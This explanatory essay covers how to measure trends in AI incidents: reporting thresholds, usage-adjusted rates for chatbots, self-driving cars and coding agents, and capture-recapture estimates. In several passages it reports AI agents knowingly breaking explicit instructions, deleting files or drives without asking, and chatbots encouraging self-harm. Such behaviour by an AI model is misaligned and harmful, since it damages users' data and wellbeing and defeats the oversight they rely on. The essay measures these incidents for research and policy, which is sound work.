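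Companies also worry about liability. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That may not reassure companies after California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and called it "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The lawsuit may well be justified, but it also gives other developers a reason to keep fewer records. Wei and Heim warn that firms sometimes do this when they fear litigation, and it would make later incident counts less reliable.

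### Why better reporting can look like worse safety

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 harmful actions in a year and staff report 5% of them, or 50. The company then sets up a confidential channel and promises not to punish anyone who uses it. The next year staff report 20% of harmful actions, and their reports help the company cut the total to 600, so it receives 120 reports. The new channel caused the number of reports to more than double and also helped reduce harmful actions by 40%.

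A regulator that treated the rise in reported incidents as a sign of failure would be punishing the company for getting better at detecting or reporting them. Staff would notice and might report fewer incidents the following year, so the count could fall even if just as many occurred.

The problem shrinks as reporting becomes more complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate by Dolbeer that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. If that is right, better reporting could raise the count by at most a tenth, so a 50% rise would mean that collisions had increased. No AI incident dataset has a comparable estimate of its coverage. An authority could produce one by auditing a random sample of a developer's logs and checking how many of the reportable incidents in them the developer had reported.

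### How low to set the threshold

The arguments for narrow thresholds are mostly about how authorities will handle the reports they receive. The European Commission argues that a focus on serious incidents keeps authorities from receiving information they don't need to act on. A working group that advised California's governor raised similar concerns about defining adverse events and paying for enough staff to monitor the reports, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, still listed how to triage incident reports among the choices California had to make.

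Investigating incident reports could take a lot of work. The Loss of Control Observatory found 306 incidents on X in July 2026. An office that spent two working days on each would need about 29 full-time investigators, mostly to look at cases that did little damage. Reporting also burdens companies, especially when duties overlap. American cybersecurity law has at least 45 federal reporting requirements across 22 agencies.

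But a law that covers only catastrophes produces too few reports to show a trend. If it captures two events a year on average, a doubling of the risk could easily be mistaken for chance. If near misses are 300 times as common, a system that also captured them would receive about 600 reports a year, enough to distinguish a 20% rise from chance. Waiting for catastrophes also means learning from each kind of failure only after it has done enormous damage. SB 53 didn't require a report of the Hugging Face breach because no one died, which is also why the breach was useful as a warning.

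More reports help measure trends only if the share of events reported is stable, and that share is least stable for minor events that people report by choice. Measuring trends and learning from incidents therefore require different systems. A mandatory system with a moderate, precise threshold, such as any unauthorised access to an outside organisation's computers, could measure trends. A company can check its logs for such access without judging what the model intended or how close it came to a disaster. A confidential voluntary system could collect near misses and odd behaviour for engineers to learn from, as long as nobody uses the number of reports as a measure of danger.

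## Adjusting counts for how much AI is used

Even with a complete count of unauthorised access, we would need to estimate how much work agents did to calculate a rate. Mengesha and colleagues proposed a way to estimate both harm and use from public data. Their method gives informative answers for chatbots and self-driving cars, but the figures published so far on agents allow only rougher calculations.

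### Fixing the question first

The method starts with a question in four parts:

- the subject, meaning who or what is at risk
- the opportunity, meaning what exposes the subject to the harm
- the risk event, which is the harm to be counted
- the timeframe

The question in their main example is how many conversations there are per calendar year in which a US user seeks support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. A question about teenagers, or about completed suicides, could have a different answer. Settling the wording in advance makes it harder for an analyst to choose the version with the most striking trend after seeing the data.

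The analyst next estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence. The top tier is direct measurement, such as official crash reports. The second combines partial sources, for example a census with a survey. The third is a range supplied by experts. The fourth is to abstain, which the analyst does if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

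Comparing the two trends gives one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per use falls | Harm per use rises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Exposure rises** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falls** | Receding | Concentrating |

"Mitigating" sounds more comforting than it should, because total harm can still be growing.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Most figures in the self-harm estimate concern OpenAI's products. In October 2025, the company said that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues combined this with ChatGPT's user numbers, assumed that 18% of users were American, and used web traffic to scale the result up to all chatbots. They estimated that there were about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

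They used OpenAI's own tests of its models to estimate how many conversations went badly. They put the share of undesired responses at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September (after the release of GPT-5), and 8% from October. Applying these shares month by month gives an estimated 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total grew by two-thirds even though the average rate fell from 60% to about 33%.

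The annual totals hide a reversal. The same inputs give roughly these figures for single months:

| | Relevant conversations | Share that went badly | Bad conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | 230,000 | 60% | 140,000 |
| July 2025 | 1,100,000 | 60% | 650,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,600,000 | 8% | 130,000 |

If the assumptions are right, total harm was falling steeply by the end of 2025, and "more harm, but less per conversation" describes the year as a whole but not its last months. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike and reversal within a period.

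Their boldest assumption is that OpenAI's figures represent every chatbot. If ChatGPT had handled two-thirds of the relevant conversations in 2025, and its competitors' rate of bad conversations had stayed at 60% all year, there would have been about 5.1 million bad conversations, an overall rate of 42%. Even if every conversation with a competitor had gone badly, the overall rate would have been 56%, still below 60%. So the direction of the trend doesn't depend much on the competitors, provided they were no better than ChatGPT in 2024.

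An average can also hide a group that is doing worse. Most of the widely reported suicides involve teenagers, and Mengesha and colleagues note that apps with chatbot characters are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. The largest such app, Character.AI, grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users between 2024 and 2025. Conversations on these apps could have become more dangerous while the national average improved.

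The 60% figure is less reliable. It comes from tests on "challenging" conversations, and bad responses are presumably rarer in ordinary ones, so both annual totals are probably too high. If the true share was a tenth of the tested share throughout, the totals were 240,000 and 400,000 bad conversations, and the trend is the same. But if OpenAI's newer models improved mainly on the kind of conversation in its tests, the real rate fell by less than the tested rate. The tests also don't cover the models that ChatGPT used before GPT-4o, so the figure for early 2024 is an extrapolation.

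An error in the 0.15% matters less. If twice as many users had such conversations, exposure and harm would both double, and the rate would stay the same.

### What the 59% means

Mengesha and colleagues attach an uncertainty factor to each estimate. A factor of 2 means that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and double the estimate. They chose 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, then repeatedly drew random values within those limits and classified each set. They counted changes of less than about 5% as flat. They reported that 58.6% of the sets were mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

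The 59% figure is more like a cautious score than the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation. The rate fell in about 82% of the draws, rose in 14% and stayed flat in 4%. To adjust for disagreement among the draws, the program subtracts the 14% from the 82%, divides the remaining 68% between the two trajectories in proportion, and moves everything else to "unclassifiable". This is a reasonable way to discourage overconfidence.

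The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although Mengesha and colleagues calculated one from the other. If they overestimated the number of users, both estimates are too high, and the error cancels when harm is divided by exposure to get the rate. If the simulation instead draws exposure and the rate, with the same overall uncertainty about harm, the mitigating score rises to about 80% and the escalating score falls to 5%. The factors of 2 and 1.5 are still rough guesses, so none of these percentages is strong evidence. Even so, the inputs support a falling rate more strongly than the published score suggests.

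### Where the method works and where it fails

The most reliable result is for self-driving cars, because companies have to report their crashes. Reported incidents involving injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 incidents per million miles to 5.4. Their score for mitigating is 91%.

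They made no adjustment for the narrower reporting rules that took effect in June 2025. Those rules could explain the whole fall only if about 740 incidents, over 40% of the year's true total, went unreported, which seems unlikely. The mileage is also uncertain because it depends on Waymo's share of the industry, and they used the average of two estimates, 49% and 68%. Using 68% alone cuts the 2025 mileage to about 137 million and raises the rate to 7.5. The rate still falls if only one of these problems applies, but the fall would be much less certain if both did.

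Three of the five cases that Mengesha and colleagues worked through ended as unclassifiable:

| Harm | What the sources show | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data breaches at large financial firms after AI-enabled attacks | Recorded breaches fell from 117 to 50 at large firms but rose from 927 to 1,300 across the sector | The number of attacks, including failed ones |
| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors | A handful of documented cases a year | The number of searches by state and local police |
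| Losses to investment scams that use deepfakes | Complaints about all investment fraud rose from about 48,000 to 73,000 | How many scams used deepfakes, and how many people the scammers approached |

In the first and third cases, the people causing the harm have good reason to hide how often they try. Banks rarely publicise failed attacks, and most people who ignore a scam advert never mention it. Even successful frauds mostly go unreported. Research that Mengesha and colleagues cite suggests that only about 5% of fraud victims complain to a government body or consumer organisation. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that exposure to deepfake scams is growing faster than losses, but they declined to classify the trend on that basis.

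Facial recognition use isn't concealed in this way, but records of it are just as sparse. Seven federal agencies logged about 60,000 searches over several years, but state and local police run most searches, and nobody systematically counts theirs. The last survey of how many cities use the technology dates from 2020. A police department could supply a better denominator from its own records, so this gap would be fairly easy to close.

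### How much agent use would have to grow

Agents aren't among the five cases. A suitable question might be how many tasks per month involve an agent knowingly breaking an explicit instruction, among tasks that users give to agents able to change files. Nobody has published good estimates of the harm or the exposure. Researchers can still calculate a break-even point, the growth in use that would explain a rise in incidents without any change in how agents behave.

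Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 4.9 times as many incidents on X in the last month of their study as in the first, while posts discussing such behaviour increased 1.7-fold. If people's willingness to report incidents grew in line with that discussion, dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves a 2.9-fold rise that comes from changes in how much agents are used and how often they misbehave. The rate of incidents per task would then be flat if agent use also grew 2.9-fold, up about 45% if use only doubled, and down about 42% if use grew fivefold.

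Discussion is a poor stand-in for willingness to report, partly because it also grows when people use agents more. Someone who starts using a coding agent may post about it several times without reporting an incident. Dividing by discussion then removes some of the growth in use, and comparing the remaining 2.9 with the full growth in use removes it again, which would make the break-even point too low. The break-even point could also be too high, if agent users became more willing to post evidence while the wider discussion of AI barely changed.

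Other assumptions about reporting give higher break-even points:

| Assumed change in willingness to report | Growth in use that leaves the rate flat |
| --- | --- |
| Grew with discussion of scheming (1.7-fold) | 2.9-fold |
| Grew with negative posts about AI (1.27-fold) | 3.9-fold |
| Didn't change | 4.9-fold |

Use may well have passed the lowest of these. *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) reported in early March that weekly users of OpenAI's coding agent had more than tripled and that the amount of text it processed had grown fivefold. Kahn dates this growth from the release of a new model in early February, while Fast Company's *Inside OpenAI's fast-growing Codex* (2026) dates it from the start of the year.

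A later announcement fits the earlier starting point better. In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users, over six times as many as when the desktop app launched in February. That implies roughly 800,000 users at launch, so the number only about doubled by early March.

Claude Code also grew quickly, with its weekly users doubling between the start of 2026 and 12 February, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026).

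None of these figures goes back to October 2025, when the study began, and OpenClaw didn't exist then. Codex reaches 2.9-fold growth even if it didn't grow in the last months of 2025. Claude Code reaches it if its users increased by 45% between October and January, which is less than they grew in the following six weeks. To reach 4.9-fold, its users would have to have grown to about two and a half times their October number by January, which is harder to assume.

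Growth in use could plausibly account for the entire rise, so the fivefold increase is weak evidence that agents became more likely to misbehave on a given task. It also isn't evidence that they became less likely to. We can't determine how much work all agents did over the five months from the growth of two products since January.

The choice of dates can greatly change the trend. After the study ended, the Loss of Control Observatory found about 5 incidents a day in June, down from 10 in the study's last month. Codex's weekly users roughly tripled between early March and the start of June, so an analyst who started in March would find that incidents per Codex user fell by more than 80%. This ratio is crude, because the incidents involve many companies' agents and users may have tired of posting about them.

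### Users, sessions, actions or hours

Codex's figures also show that whether an incident rate rises or falls can depend on the denominator. If incidents involving a product rose 4.9-fold while its users tripled, incidents per user would rise by 63%. If the text it processed grew fivefold over the same period, incidents per unit of text would fall by 2%.

Two studies of how Claude is used give some context for such totals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code and other companies' agents that run on Claude. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026.

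| Denominator | What is known | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Codex's tripled in about two months | Ignores how much each person delegates |
| Text processed | Codex's grew fivefold | Rises when models reason at greater length, even if they do nothing more |
| Sessions | A typical Claude Code session has about four turns, with some ten actions per prompt | Leaves out agents that run without a person present |
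| Actions | About 0.8% of actions by agents on Claude appear irreversible | Gives tasks with many small steps more weight |
| Hours of autonomous work | The longest Claude Code turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 | Falls when a faster model does the same work |

Hours of use are hard to summarise, though they might seem the closest equivalent to miles driven. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns nearly doubled in length, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Estimating hours by multiplying the number of turns by the median would miss the long unattended runs, where much of the trouble may happen.

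Counting incidents per session has a different problem, because the kind of work done in sessions changes. The share of sessions that Anthropic classified as operating software, such as deploying it or running data pipelines, rose from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in this work can affect live systems. If these sessions were ten times as likely as others to produce an incident, the shift alone would raise the number of incidents per session by about 28%, even if the model stayed the same.

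How people supervise AI also changes with experience. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who have had 750 sessions. Experienced users' sessions therefore offer more opportunities for an unwanted action to go through.

The best denominator is specific to the harm. For erased drives, it would be the number of times an agent ran a delete command without asking first. Anthropic could count this for Claude Code, where it can follow a session from start to finish. It couldn't easily count it for agents that other companies build on Claude, because it sees their individual requests but has no reliable way to link them into tasks. Those companies could count it themselves. A developer that published its number of unapproved deletions each quarter would make its incident reports much more informative.

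### An index that falls by 80%

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, finds that incidents fell relative to AI use, contrary to headlines about surging incidents. It sets an index of incidents and an index of AI use to 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

The incident index averages four series: generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and one series each from OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures about matters such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index averages the number of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. It gives double weight to spending.

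The fall doesn't depend on any one series. When each is left out in turn, the 2025 ratio is still between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. But this test can't detect a bias that most of the series share, and several of them probably capture a shrinking fraction of what goes wrong. Editors' time may limit the AI Incident Database's count. If use grows much faster than editors can add records, records per use will fall even if AI goes wrong just as often. Counts of lawsuits filed in 2025 will also miss many of that year's disputes over harm, because they won't have reached a court by the end of the year.

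The paper describes the incident index as a weak measure that mixes actual harm, allegations, and misuse that a company prevented. A ban raises the index even though it may stop harm. If companies found more violations because their detection improved, the true fall would be larger than the published one. According to the paper, however, underreporting is probably the dominant bias in the database. Most of the usage figures concern consumers, so the index provides little information about agents.

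Only one of its comparisons uses incidents and usage from the same company. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. Actions and reports per message therefore fell by about 12%, a much smaller fall than in the composite. The comparison is still imperfect because OpenAI's rules and detection methods may have changed, but both numbers cover the same product.

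The corresponding author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the index, and the co-authors include employees of the insurers Generali and QBE and the broker Aon. Others come from universities, research institutes, Anthropic and OpenAI. The insurance companies benefit if agents look insurable, which a falling rate supports. They also benefit if customers are worried enough to buy cover, and the paper argues that the worst incidents are becoming more severe. Both claims could be true despite these interests. The 12% figure is a better guide to the rate than the 80% figure, but neither measures the severity of the incidents.

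### Estimating missed cases from two lists

A different approach is to estimate how many incidents the databases miss. Epidemiologists estimate missed cases with capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between two incomplete lists.

If one list contains 60 incidents and another contains 40, with 12 on both, the first list includes 30% of the incidents on the second (12 of 40). If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first includes about 30% of all incidents too, so the total is about 200 (60 divided by 0.3). The two lists contain 88 different incidents, so about 112 are on neither list.

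The calculation works only if appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to appear on the other. Lists drawn from the same news coverage don't meet this condition. If journalists cover 100 of 400 incidents, and one database picks up 60 of those while another independently picks up 40, about 24 will appear in both. The method then gives a total of 60 × 40 ÷ 24, or 100, which is a good estimate of how many incidents made the news but leaves out the other 300.

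Mengesha and colleagues believe that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor share many of their sources, so a large overlap between them would be poor evidence that they had found most incidents. In 2025 the AI Incident Database contained six individual self-harm cases and the OECD's monitor contained three. If two cases were on both lists, there would be seven distinct cases, and the method would estimate a total of nine. The estimate of two missed cases would show that few cases reported in the press were missing from both databases, but not that few were missing overall.

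Combining a news database with posts on X could cause the opposite error. A fatal accident is likely to make the news, while a deleted folder is more likely to be reported on X, so the two sources may overlap less than they would by chance. If the first example had only 6 shared incidents instead of 12, the estimate would double to 400. The estimate also rises when two entries describe the same event but nobody recognises the match, which is a particular risk with developers' anonymised disclosures.

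The most useful second list would be a random sample of an agent's logs, because newsworthy incidents would be no more likely to be selected than dull ones. If reviewers found 50 incidents in such a sample and users had publicly reported 2 of them, the reporting rate would be about 4%. With only two matches, the true rate could easily be 1% or 12%, so the sample would have to be large. Repeating this each year would show whether a rise in public reports came from more incidents or from more reporting.
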